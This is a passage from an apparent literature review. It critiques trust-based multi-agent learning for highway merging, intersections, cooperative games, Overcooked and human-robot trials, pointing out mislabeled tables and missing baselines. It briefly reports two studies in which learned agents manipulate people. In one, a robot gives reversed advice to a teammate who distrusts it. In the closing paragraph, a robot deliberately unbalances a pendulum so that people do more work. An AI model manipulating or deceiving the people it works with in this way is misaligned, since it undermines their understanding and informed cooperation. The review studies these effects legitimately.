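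The absolute numbers also look strange. At 900 vehicles an hour, about 180 cars merge each hour, so a 2.5% collision rate means four or five collisions an hour on one ramp. Pan and colleagues also describe the rate as the share of merges that end in "conflict", so it may include near misses. Ten kilometres should take about 333 seconds at the cars' desired speed, not 700. A motorway lane can carry about 2,000 vehicles an hour, but each main lane in this "high" demand gets only about 360. Merging cars in the simulation seem to block the road much more than real ones would. I'd use the results to compare controllers, not to predict what would happen on a highway.

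The recovery test is more relevant to trust, because a trust score should help cars adapt to a new mix of partners. Pan and colleagues suddenly cut the share of automated cars from 70% to 30% and measured how long the main road took to regain 90% of its earlier flow. Trust-MARL took half as long as learning without cooperation. However, Trust-MARL had been trained in heavy traffic at exactly those two shares, which could explain part of the gap if the other learner had not. The trust method without learning also recovered faster than the learner without trust. This is weak evidence that trust helps, since those two controllers differ in many other ways.

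In another simulation, demand rose to a peak of 1,000 vehicles an hour on the main road and 250 on the ramp. For the first 90 minutes, Trust-MARL got 10% to 15% more vehicles through the bottleneck than the next best controller, and it delayed the drop in capacity by about 15 minutes. Its main-road flow then fell towards zero about 15 minutes earlier than the others'. Pan and colleagues think cooperation had used up the available gaps sooner. If demand had already faded by then, the road may instead have cleared sooner, which would be an improvement.

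Pan and colleagues also compared Trust-MARL's training rewards with those of four standard learning algorithms. Trust-MARL is built on one of these, MASAC, so comparing the two comes close to testing the same learner with and without trust. Trust-MARL reached a higher reward, faster and with less variation between runs. But a changing λ can inflate the reward, so their ablation study matters more.

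### A table with two readings

An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Pan and colleagues give these results for heavy traffic and label all three columns as percentage reductions relative to fixed rules:

| Version | Collision rate | Travel time | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory only | 2.1 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| Learning only | 1.7 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| Learning and game theory | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
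| Full system with trust | 1.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

If these figures are reductions, the full system is the worst of the four, and adding trust makes every measure worse. Pan and colleagues conclude the opposite. They write that the full system cuts collisions *to* 1.2% but travel time *by* 3.8% and jerk *by* 7.4%, so they treat the first column as a level and the other two as reductions. Even on that reading, the other three versions reduce travel time and jerk more.

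If all the columns are levels, so that lower is better, they fit the conclusion but not the other results. Trust-MARL's collision rate in heavy traffic was at least 2.5%, even with every car automated, not 1.2%. A lower share of automated cars can't explain the difference, because collisions rose as the share fell. It's also unclear what a travel time of 3.8% would be a percentage of. I suspect the columns are mislabeled, since Pan and colleagues are unlikely to have missed their system coming last on everything, but that guess is a poor basis for saying how much trust helps. Adding trust changes the three values by a fifth to a quarter, and whether the change is for better or worse depends on which reading is right.

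Even with correct labels, the ablation would lack a version with a fixed weight chosen by testing several values. Its description also doesn't give the weight that cars use without the trust score. Pan and colleagues say that cars without trust "over-commit to cooperation" and then brake harshly when a partner defects. If so, a lower constant weight might also have solved the problem.

*Trust-Based Multi-Agent Framework for On-Ramp Merging Integrating Large Language Models* describes a similar merging system that adds a fine-tuned language model to coordinate traffic across a wider area. Its abstract reports significant improvements in safety, efficiency, comfort and adaptability but gives no figures. The language model makes the contribution of trust harder to isolate without tests that remove one component at a time.

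### What fixed weights can do in traffic

The missing baseline wouldn't be hard to build, because other researchers have trained cars with fixed weights for the same kind of road. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared selfish automated cars with altruistic ones in a highway merge that included human-driven vehicles. Without using a trust score, the altruistic cars produced more successful merges and smoother, safer traffic.

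*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) expresses the weight as an angle. An angle between fully selfish and fully selfless gave the best result for traffic as a whole. Poots found the same pattern in the merges described earlier.

In Poots's merges, going from selfish to balanced cut hard braking by more than three quarters, with a weight that never changed. Any sensible weight should therefore be expected to improve greatly on selfish or rule-based cars, so Trust-MARL has to be judged against a higher standard than those cars. The simulators and measures differ, so these results don't show that a fixed weight would beat Trust-MARL.

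A fixed-weight car can adapt to human drivers in other ways. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) has altruistic cars learn from experience how human drivers make decisions, without a separate model of the driver. Such a car could learn to leave more room when a driver behaves erratically, while still giving her interests the same weight. Pan and colleagues cite this work but don't test against it. They could do so by rerunning the same traffic with λ fixed at several values between 0 and 0.5.

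In the junction simulation by Peng and colleagues, the car with the correct trust value also did better than one that didn't signal at all. But the simulated drivers' trust stayed at 0.6 throughout, so a designer could have entered that number once, and the test doesn't show whether updating it would help.

### Trust at an intersection

The cleanest comparison with a trust-free agent in traffic comes from a paper older than Trust-MARL, *A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2021). It studies an intersection without traffic lights, where a central manager decides which vehicles may enter. Each vehicle asks for permission, and the manager simulates its path with a safety buffer around it. If its buffer overlaps another vehicle's, the manager rejects the request and the vehicle has to ask again.

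The standard version gives every vehicle a buffer of 1 because it assumes they will all follow instructions closely. It fails when some vehicles don't obey. Cheng and colleagues trained a learner to choose the buffers, then trained the same learner again with each vehicle's trust score as an extra input.

Their score comes from a formalism called subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After $r$ good observations and $s$ bad ones, belief is $r/(r+s+2)$ and uncertainty is $2/(r+s+2)$. Trust is belief plus half the uncertainty:

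$$T = \frac{r}{r+s+2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{r+s+2} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

This is equivalent to the count that starts from Beta(1,1), so it has the same weakness with partners whose behavior changes. In Cheng and colleagues' platoon experiments, a vehicle with a good record that starts sending false acceleration data loses trust more slowly than a newcomer that does so.

For the intersection, they trained each learner ten times under the same conditions. Each episode had ten vehicles crossing ten intersections. The table shows how much the version with trust reduced collisions:

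| Untrusted vehicles | Compared with the learner without trust | Compared with a fixed buffer of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 64% |
| 40% | 50% | 83% |
| 60% | 64% | 79% |
| 80% | 18% | 84% |
| 100% | 72% | 89% |

The middle column is good evidence that the trust input helped this learner, but it is less clear why. When every vehicle is untrusted, the obvious policy is to keep a large buffer from all of them, and a learner without the trust input could find that policy too. Yet the trust input made the biggest difference in this case. Maybe the untrusted vehicles differed in how badly they behaved, or the trust input mainly made training easier by indicating how dangerous the traffic was overall.

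The comparison with a fixed buffer is weaker because 1 was the only fixed size tested. Larger buffers prevent collisions but let fewer vehicles through. Cheng and colleagues compare collisions but not throughput, so the learner with trust may have avoided some collisions by making vehicles wait. When they changed the reward to ignore throughput and penalise collisions heavily, the learner with trust chose large buffers and had no collisions. A large fixed buffer might have done equally well. A fair test would plot collisions against throughput for several fixed sizes and check whether the learner with trust does better than all of them.

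Cheng and colleagues also added trust scores to a learning traffic-light controller, in a simulation where untrusted vehicles might turn left from the right-hand lane. The controller had fewer collisions with trust scores than without them at every share of untrusted vehicles. In both systems, trust changes how carefully the controller handles a vehicle but not the weight it gives the vehicle's interests. Adjusting caution in this way is one alternative to a changing λ, and so far it has better evidence.

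### Learning whom to ignore

Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) gave agents a simpler task in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Sixteen agents sit on a four-by-four grid, and each holds a 0 or a 1, where 1 is the correct value. At every step, each reliable agent picks at random from its own value and those of the neighbours it trusts, while unreliable agents always send 0. Trust is also 0 or 1, and at each step an agent can switch its trust in one neighbour. It learns when to switch through Q-learning.

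Over 30 random seeds, the learners reached the correct value more often than agents that trusted everyone. This held for different numbers of unreliable agents, on grids of up to 100 agents, and when the unreliable agents sent random values instead of always 0. Fung and colleagues also included an "oracle" that was given the list of reliable neighbours from the start. Compared with the oracle, the learners trusted too few neighbours, and their trust was often wrong or one-sided.

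One likely reason is that an agent gets a reward of +1 only if it and all its neighbours hold the correct value, and −1 otherwise. Taken literally, this rule means that an agent next to an unreliable neighbour that always sends 0 can never earn +1, so the agents with the most reason to distrust a neighbour would learn nothing from their rewards about whether to trust it.

The trust here also responds less to partners' behaviour than it might seem to. An agent decides whom to trust by looking only at its current list of trusted neighbours, not at the values they send. Because the unreliable agents stay in the same places through all 20,000 training episodes of a run, an agent can learn by trial and error to drop a particular neighbour. It would then drop that neighbour in a new episode even if the neighbour had become reliable, whereas a trust score should change with what the partner does.

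The study includes two fixed agents, "trust everyone" and the oracle, but leaves out "trust no one". An agent that trusts no one keeps its starting value, which was correct 70% to 100% of the time at the noise levels Fung and colleagues used. With no noise, it would be right every time. Given how little the learners trusted each other, this is the fixed agent I would most like to see them compared with.

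### Emergent Trust Learning

A newer method changes how an agent explores instead of whom it listens to or how much it cares. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, call it Emergent Trust Learning, or ETL. It adds a trust score to an ordinary learner and leaves the reward alone. The agent doesn't need to recognise its partners, because the score can describe how supportive its surroundings have been. The score runs from −1 to 1 and changes by

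$$T' = T + k_s\,s - k_d\,d + k_m\,(\bar{T} - T)$$

where $s$ measures support, such as food left on a shared platform, and $d$ measures harm or unfairness. $\bar{T}$ is a long-term average of the agent's own trust, and the three $k$ values set how strongly each part counts.

This rule behaves differently from a running average. The terms for support and harm don't shrink as trust approaches its limits, and the long-term average only slows the movement, because it follows the score. Suppose that each good act gives $s = 1$, each bad act gives $d = 1$, and a fraction $r$ of acts are good. Trust then rises on average whenever

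$$r > \frac{k_d}{k_s + k_d}$$

and it keeps rising until it is close to 1. If harm counts twice as much as support, a partner who behaves well 70% of the time eventually gets about the same trust as one who always does. The score measures which side of a line the partner is on and says little about how reliable she is.

Trust then affects exploration, the share of the time an agent tries something other than what it has learned. The exploration rate $\epsilon$ grows by 10% per step if trust has been unstable, up to a maximum of 0.9, and shrinks by 0.5% per step if trust has been stable. An agent that starts at 0.1 reaches the maximum after 24 unstable steps and needs about 440 stable steps to return to 0.1.

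Trust also affects the choice of action. The published rule gives an action a probability of $1-\epsilon$ if trust is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, and $\epsilon$ otherwise. It doesn't specify the action, but Chen, Barbero and colleagues write that agents "exploit cooperative actions when trust is high". If the action is cooperation, an agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ cooperates 90% of the time when both conditions hold and 10% otherwise. Some of the cooperation would then come directly from the rule, not from learning. With $\epsilon$ above 0.5, the rule would also make agents cooperate less when they trust than when they don't, which is surely unintended.

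In the grid game, agents move around a grid and harvest tiles, which then need time to recover. Over 30 runs, ETL agents had fewer conflicts than the same learner without trust, kept fewer tiles in recovery and left more resources at the end. This is the right comparison, but agents that were bad at harvesting would also produce all three results. Chen, Barbero and colleagues describe the individual returns as strong but give no figures for them, so it's hard to tell whether the ETL agents held back or harvested poorly.

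In the tower game, four agents live on four floors, and a platform with four units of food stops at each floor from the top down. Each agent can eat zero, one or two units, and the agents swap floors at random after every round. An agent's reward is the number of units it eats, or −1 if it starves. ETL agents succeeded more than 90% of the time, while agents using two standard methods, Q-learning and Monte Carlo control, never achieved stable cooperation.

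A fixed rule of always taking one unit would match or beat ETL in this game, because everyone survives if all agents follow it. A changing score could do better if some agents were greedy and others weren't, but all the agents in the tower used the same method. ETL's success rate was also high from the start and stayed flat. Chen, Barbero and colleagues suggest that ETL converged quickly from a favourable starting point, but a starting point that good leaves little for learning to improve.

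They then forced all the agents to take two units for 200 episodes. The success rate took about 3,000 episodes to pass 90% again. This is better evidence that ETL can learn to cooperate, because the agents started out failing. It also shows how much the starting point matters, as in the feedback model, where the same two partners could settle into trust or distrust. They don't report how the two standard methods perform after the same treatment.

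ETL played 500-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against agents that always cooperate, always defect, move at random or play tit for tat. It also played two agents that switch once, one from cooperation to defection and the other from defection to cooperation. A game counted as a success if the player averaged more than 2.5 points per round, and ETL had the highest success rate.

That threshold affects the ranking. No strategy can average more than 1 point against an agent that always defects, so every strategy fails against it. Against a random player, tit for tat averages 2.25, just below the threshold, while always defecting averages 3. ETL could therefore overtake tit for tat simply by learning to defect against the random player, which is sensible but has little to do with maintaining cooperation. Average points against each opponent would be more informative.

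Chen, Barbero and colleagues included the agent that switches to defection to test whether an opponent could exploit ETL's trust. ETL lost some rounds and then stopped cooperating. But an opponent that switches permanently is the easiest kind of exploiter to deal with. A cleverer one would defect just seldom enough to keep ETL's trust high, which is slightly under a third of rounds if harm counts twice as much as support. As long as ETL kept cooperating, the exploiter would average almost 3.7 points and ETL about 2. These scores aren't a prediction, because the underlying learner might notice its losses and respond, so the next test should use this opponent.

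### How much room a fixed policy leaves

None of these studies searched for the best fixed agent and then tried to beat it. Pant and Yu came closest, on their platform for rivals who also cooperate. In five collective-action games, such as team production and public goods, they compared a learner with the best policy that never changes its level of cooperation. The learner outperformed that policy in all five games and with every random seed, but by only 0.62% to 1.29%.

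A margin this small is to be expected if partners differ little. The agents in each game all learned by the same method, so there were no habitual exploiters to detect. The learner also didn't keep a trust score of its own. The comparison is with a fixed *action*, which is easier to beat than a fixed weight because an agent with a fixed weight can still cooperate more in some situations than in others. The result is mainly a warning that the best fixed agent can be very hard to improve on.

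Pant and Yu compared types of learner in the trust games on the same platform. The best independent learner scored 7.7% higher than the best learner trained with a central evaluator (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 13.1%). They suggest that a central evaluator works less well when trust keeps changing as the agents act. Trust-MARL's base learner, MASAC, also uses a central evaluator, so it may not be the best choice for agents whose trust changes.

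They also trained learners with and without a fixed weight on partners' payoffs. In the trust games, the weight accounted for a median of 24% of a learner's return, the lowest of the four groups of games. Part of that 24% arises because a reward that includes partners' payoffs is usually larger. Even so, five of the 70 combinations of learner and trust game had a lower return with the weight than without it. A fixed weight can therefore reduce a learner's return in trust games, and a weight that changes might do better. The platform already has the trust games and the 101 constant policies, but testing this would require adding a learner with its own trust score and partners who differ from one another.

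## Experiments with human participants

People vary in more ways than simulated partners, which differ only in ways a programmer thought of. People also learn during the experiment and sometimes take advantage of an accommodating machine. Researchers have run a fair number of trials with people, but very few isolate the effect of a changing trust score. In most of them, the score is also the machine's estimate of how much the person trusts it, not its trust in the person.

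### Thirty-six drivers and a merging car

The TGLD lane-changing system is one of the few traffic systems with a trust score that has been tested with human drivers. Pan and colleagues recruited 18 aggressive and 18 defensive drivers for a simulator with a surround screen. An automated car on the ramp signalled to merge, and the driver decided whether to let it in. The questionnaires showed high trust in 21 cases and low trust in 15.

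Trust enters through the payoff of a "coalition" of nearby vehicles:

$$v = \sum_{\text{automated}} u_i + \sum_{\text{human}} p_j\,u_j$$

Here $u$ is a vehicle's own payoff from safety, comfort and speed, and $p_j$ is the estimated trust of human driver $j$ in the automated car. Suppose that holding back lowers the car's payoff by 2 and raises the driver's by 3. Holding back then raises the weighted total only if $3p_j$ is more than 2, so the car should hold back for a driver whose trust is above 0.67. The car's own payoff always has a weight of 1, so the driver's share of the total weight, which is the cooperation weight λ, is $p_j/(1+p_j)$. This share is never more than one half, a sensible limit that the same group's Trust-MARL lacks.

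It is hard to tell whether this formula affects how the car treats a human driver. Pan and colleagues split each conflict into pairs of vehicles, and a car paired with a human plays a non-cooperative game, in which each side pursues its own payoff. The car's payoff includes a term called trust, but that term doesn't contain $p_j$. It rewards the car for being predictable and for making a favourable response from the driver likely. Pan and colleagues also write that the car should consider cooperating with a driver who trusts it, but give no rule for when.

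Merges went more smoothly with drivers who reported high trust. Among defensive drivers with high trust, the median of the smallest time headway (the gap to the other vehicle, in seconds) was 2.44 seconds. Among defensive drivers with low trust, it fell as low as 0.84 seconds. But the drivers answered the trust questionnaire after the merge, so a smooth merge may have caused the high trust. The number of cases also equals the number of drivers, so each driver apparently contributed only one merge, which can't show what happens as trust changes from one encounter to the next.

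Pan and colleagues then compared the system with a version that had no trust mechanism. With the trust mechanism, average speeds were higher (13 to 15 metres per second instead of 11 to 13, p < 0.001) and maximum jerk was lower (p = 0.002). The smallest time headway didn't differ significantly (p = 0.157), but this doesn't show that safety was unaffected.

This comparison probably didn't involve people. Pan and colleagues describe testing both versions in identical merging simulations and mention no drivers, and a person can't drive the same merge twice in exactly the same way. They don't say which parts they removed to make the version without trust. If it also lost the reward for being predictable, the gain could come entirely from a car that hesitates less, not from $p_j$. The study therefore provides human data on trust and merging, and it compares versions with and without trust, but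 apparently not with human participants. It doesn't check the estimated trust against the questionnaires.

### Why copies make poor training partners

The homogeneous approach has been tested with people much more thoroughly, mostly in Overcooked. In this video game, two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions into pots and deliver soups for a joint reward. The simplest way to train an agent for it is self-play, in which the agent practises with a copy of itself.

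Self-play fails with new partners because the copies settle on private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simpler task, in which two agents score only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. An agent that always goes to the first goal does perfectly with its copy, as does one that always goes to the second. If half of all training runs produce each habit, two agents from different runs will succeed only half the time. Neither has any reason to learn to check where its partner is heading, because its copy always goes to the same goal.

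Zhang and colleagues also found such habits in Overcooked. In a ring-shaped kitchen, some self-play agents holding an onion in one corner moved clockwise and others anticlockwise. Even skilled cooks will block each other if they go opposite ways around a narrow ring.

Overcooked became the standard test after Carroll, Shah and colleagues used it in 2019 to study coordination between people and AI. They also released recordings of people playing, which later researchers have used to build simulated human players. In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues proposed a training method that needs no human data. They trained several self-play agents from different random starting points and saved early, middle and late versions of each. The final agent then practised with all of these versions, so it encountered partners with different habits and levels of skill.

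Later work varied the kitchen as well as the partner. Zhang and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that a single self-play agent could coordinate well with people if it had trained in many different kitchens. Self-play can therefore work with people, although it leaves agents with conventions. In the two-goal task, an agent trained this way scored only about half as much with new partners and new goal positions as an agent that Zhang and colleagues also trained with varied partners.

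Their agent trained in generated kitchens with a pool of six self-play agents, each saved at three levels of skill. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which is difficult without some idea of what the partner will do. They then recruited 73 people online, and each person played a short game with each of six agents, in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. Four of the other agents had trained in the test kitchens, which the new agent had never seen.

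The most informative comparison is with the fifth rival, the self-play agent trained in many kitchens. The new agent differed from it in two ways, having both varied partners and the prediction task, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The human trial didn't include plain self-play in a single kitchen.

Other trials suggest the same conclusion. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that an agent trained with varied, imperfect partners did well with 40 people, although scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), 30 people played with three agents, each trained with partners by a different method. Some played in teams of two people and one agent. Keeping a separate trust score for each partner might be most useful in such a team, but the trial compared training methods.

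### Working out what kind of partner this is

An agent without a trust variable can also adapt during a game. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate the partner's skill level from their agent's internal state, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. With human partners, the estimates loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience they reported.

The agent's behaviour also changed with the partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion and could choose between two pots. With a well-trained partner, it used the nearest pot and left the partner to fill the other. With a beginner, it more often walked to the pot that needed one last onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

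This comes close to a trust score for competence. The agent forms an expectation of its partner from her actions and relies on her more if she is good. But training produced the whole mechanism, without a hand-written update rule or threshold, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how it helps.

They also found that the agent predicted people's movements better when the game was going well, so predictability seems to reflect skill in this kitchen. This supports Di Rienzo and colleagues' method of scoring partners by how predictable they are, at least for tasks with a shared goal.

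Self-play is a weak baseline, and agents that train with varied partners or infer their partner's type already beat it. If a trust-based agent also beat self-play in a trial with people, that would not show that trust contributes something. To show that, researchers would have to add a trust score to an agent like the one from Zhang and colleagues and test both versions with the same people.

Overcooked is also a poor test of a changing λ. Both cooks receive the same reward $r$, so the agent's objective is $(1-\lambda)r + \lambda r = r$, whatever λ is. Trust can still help the agent predict its partner or divide the work, but it can't change the agent's objective. Testing whether trust changes how much weight the agent gives its partner's reward requires a game in which helping the partner lowers the agent's own reward.

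A few researchers have added trust to games like this, but without people in the final test. In the 2024 dissertation *Human-Agent Teaming*, Jafari Meimandi trained an Overcooked agent to predict its partner's trust from gameplay and gave it extra reward for building trust. It outperformed standard agents when paired with human proxies. In *ToP-ToM* (2023), Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi used simulated players to train and test a robot that advises a teammate in the card game Cheat. When they rewarded it only for the team's success, it learned to give reversed advice to a teammate who distrusted it.

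### Robots that slow down or ask for help

Trials of robots that adapt to a person's estimated trust go back at least ten years and include the table-clearing experiments of Chen and colleagues, in which the robot cleared the bottles first. The merging study in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* is still the closest any human trial has come to testing an agent that changes how cooperative it is. It compared a controller that switched styles with two that each kept to one.

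Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, built a simulated drone that becomes cautious when it loses its supervisor's trust. The drone followed roads, forest paths and coastlines while the supervisor watched its camera and could take over the steering. Every three seconds, Xu and Dudek's Optimo model estimated the supervisor's trust, partly from answers to regular prompts about whether it had changed. If the estimate fell far enough below its recent peak, the drone slowed down and smoothed its steering until trust recovered. Xu set the thresholds for each supervisor using that person's behaviour in earlier sessions.

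Forty-six people from McGill University's computer science department, most of them robotics students, worked with three versions of a robot in varying order. The mild version slowed to 80% of normal speed and the strong one to 60%. The third, the baseline, had no trust estimate. All three learned from the supervisor's corrections, so even the baseline was capable and adaptive.

On average, both trust-reacting drones covered more of the route and needed fewer interventions than the baseline. But none of the separate measures, which also included people's ratings of trust and collaboration, showed a significant difference in size. Xu therefore ranked the three drones for each person:

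| Ranking based on | p value | Agreement between people (0 = none, 1 = complete) |
|---|---|---|
| Route coverage and interventions | 0.061 | 0.06 |
| Ratings of trust and collaboration | 0.003 | 0.13 |

The last column is Kendall's W, a standard effect size, calculated from the reported test statistics and the 46 participants. The mild version came first in both rankings, but participants agreed little on how to rank the versions. They trusted the strong version least of the three, even though they considered it more collaborative than the baseline. Many found its slowness frustrating, so an agent's reaction to lost trust can evidently reduce trust further if it is annoying enough.

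Xu considers both hypotheses confirmed, but the ranking by coverage and interventions is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The larger problem is that the experiment had no control in which the drone slowed down without estimating trust, for example by slowing whenever the supervisor took over or by always flying at 80% of normal speed. Slowing down gives everyone more time on a difficult coastline, so either control might have done as well as the mild version.

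Twelve of the participants then supervised the mild version and the baseline from the passenger seat of a real electric vehicle, which drove a one-kilometre gravel course at the Canadian Space Agency at up to 20 kilometres an hour. The mild version finished a little faster on average and received better ratings, but no difference was significant. The test statistics correspond to 7 of the 12 people doing better with the mild version and 8 rating it higher. If people were equally likely to prefer either one, 8 or more of 12 would rate the mild version higher about one time in five.

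Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) reported a much larger effect in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*. In their experiment, a simulated robot collects objects from supermarket shelves. It can try to collect an object itself or ask the supervisor to do it by remote control. The team gets 3 points if the robot succeeds, loses 4 if it fails, gets 1 if it asks for help, and gets nothing if the supervisor interrupts an attempt. The robot succeeds 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% of the time with hard ones.

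Mangalindan and colleagues estimated from the behaviour of 33 people in a first experiment that a supervisor lets a robot try a hard object 94% of the time when her trust is high and 43% when it is low. Under the resulting model, the robot's best plan is never to ask for help with easy objects, and to ask for help with hard ones unless the probability that trust is high is above 0.73. In a second experiment, 18 other people worked with a robot that followed this plan and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the one that didn't (p = 0.0007), and people reported more trust in the robot that asked.

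Never asking for help had the highest expected score of any fixed rule, but only by a small margin. Leaving the robot alone with a hard object is worth $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$ points on average. Supervisors interrupted 18% of these attempts in the first experiment, which lowers the value to 1.02. Asking for help is always worth 1 point. The two fixed rules therefore differ by less than half a point over the 20 hard objects in each block, and Mangalindan and colleagues tested only one of them.

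A robot that always asked for help with hard objects might have done considerably better than the one that never asked. Both rules should average about 76 points with the 20 easy objects included, but the robot that never asked had a median of only 69, presumably because people interrupted it more than expected or it was unlucky. Always asking would have avoided both risks, and scoring the expected 76 would have closed almost half the gap without any estimate of trust.

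The effect is also surprisingly large given the model. If trust were always high, the robot would average $0.94 \times 1.25$, or about 1.18 points, for a hard object and about 79 points in total. The model therefore predicts that tracking trust adds roughly 3 points, but the medians differed by 15. One failure instead of a success changes the score by 7 points, so chance could have widened the gap considerably. People may also have responded to requests for help more strongly than the model assumes. The model estimates from the first experiment that a request turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the effect is very uncertain.

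This is still the strongest result in favour of a robot that responds to trust. The robot uses an honest method, asking for help when it expects the person to step in anyway. The experiment shows that this works better than never asking, but not that the robot has to estimate trust to decide when to ask.

### More trust, same performance

A robot can also adapt to what a person wants. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) tested this in a simulated search of 40 sites for armed attackers. At each site, the robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which protects a soldier's health but takes about 15 seconds. People differ in how they weigh health against time, and the robot can infer a person's weights from her choices.

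Each participant worked with three robots. One assumed that her weights matched its own. Another learned her weights but used them only to predict her behaviour and trust. The third adopted her weights as its own. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the robots started with a good guess at the weights, based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 people, they started without one. Trust ranges from 0 to 1, and performance combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by the person's stated preference.

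| Robot | Trust, good first guess | Performance, good first guess | Trust, no first guess | Performance, no first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes shared weights | 0.73 | 61.5 | 0.42 | 45.9 |
| Learns weights, keeps its own | 0.71 | 60.3 | 0.45 | 49.1 |
| Adopts the person's weights | 0.72 | 55.8 | 0.65 | 51.6 |

When the robot had a good first guess, adapting made no significant difference to trust or performance, and people said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that learned nothing. Without a first guess, adapting raised trust by more than one standard deviation and reduced workload. Performance rose by about a third of a standard deviation, which was not significant. An experiment with 24 people could easily miss a real effect of that size, but performance fell by a similar amount in the first experiment.

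*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) offers a convincing reason why trust rose much more than performance. People could read the drone's estimate of the threat, so they made much the same decisions whatever the robot recommended. The adaptive robot learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. Agreement rose from 28 of the 40 sites to 36, which people liked, but the advice could do little to improve their decisions.

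The robot whose setting was fixed at the average of earlier participants earned more trust (0.73) than the adaptive robot that started from scratch (0.65). The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that designers should collect data on typical users before they build a robot that adapts to each one. All three robots had the same model of the person's trust, so these experiments don't test a trust variable.

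Higher trust can also fail to produce good teamwork when a robot exploits it. Losey and Sadigh had people balance a pendulum together with a robot that was rewarded both for keeping it upright and for getting the person to do more of the work. As in their plate-carrying example, the robot planned its actions on the assumption that the person trusted it. It deliberately unbalanced the pendulum, and people responded by doing more of the balancing, so modelling trust was a success as measured by the robot's reward. People's answers afterwards suggested that they had misunderstood what the robot was trying to do.
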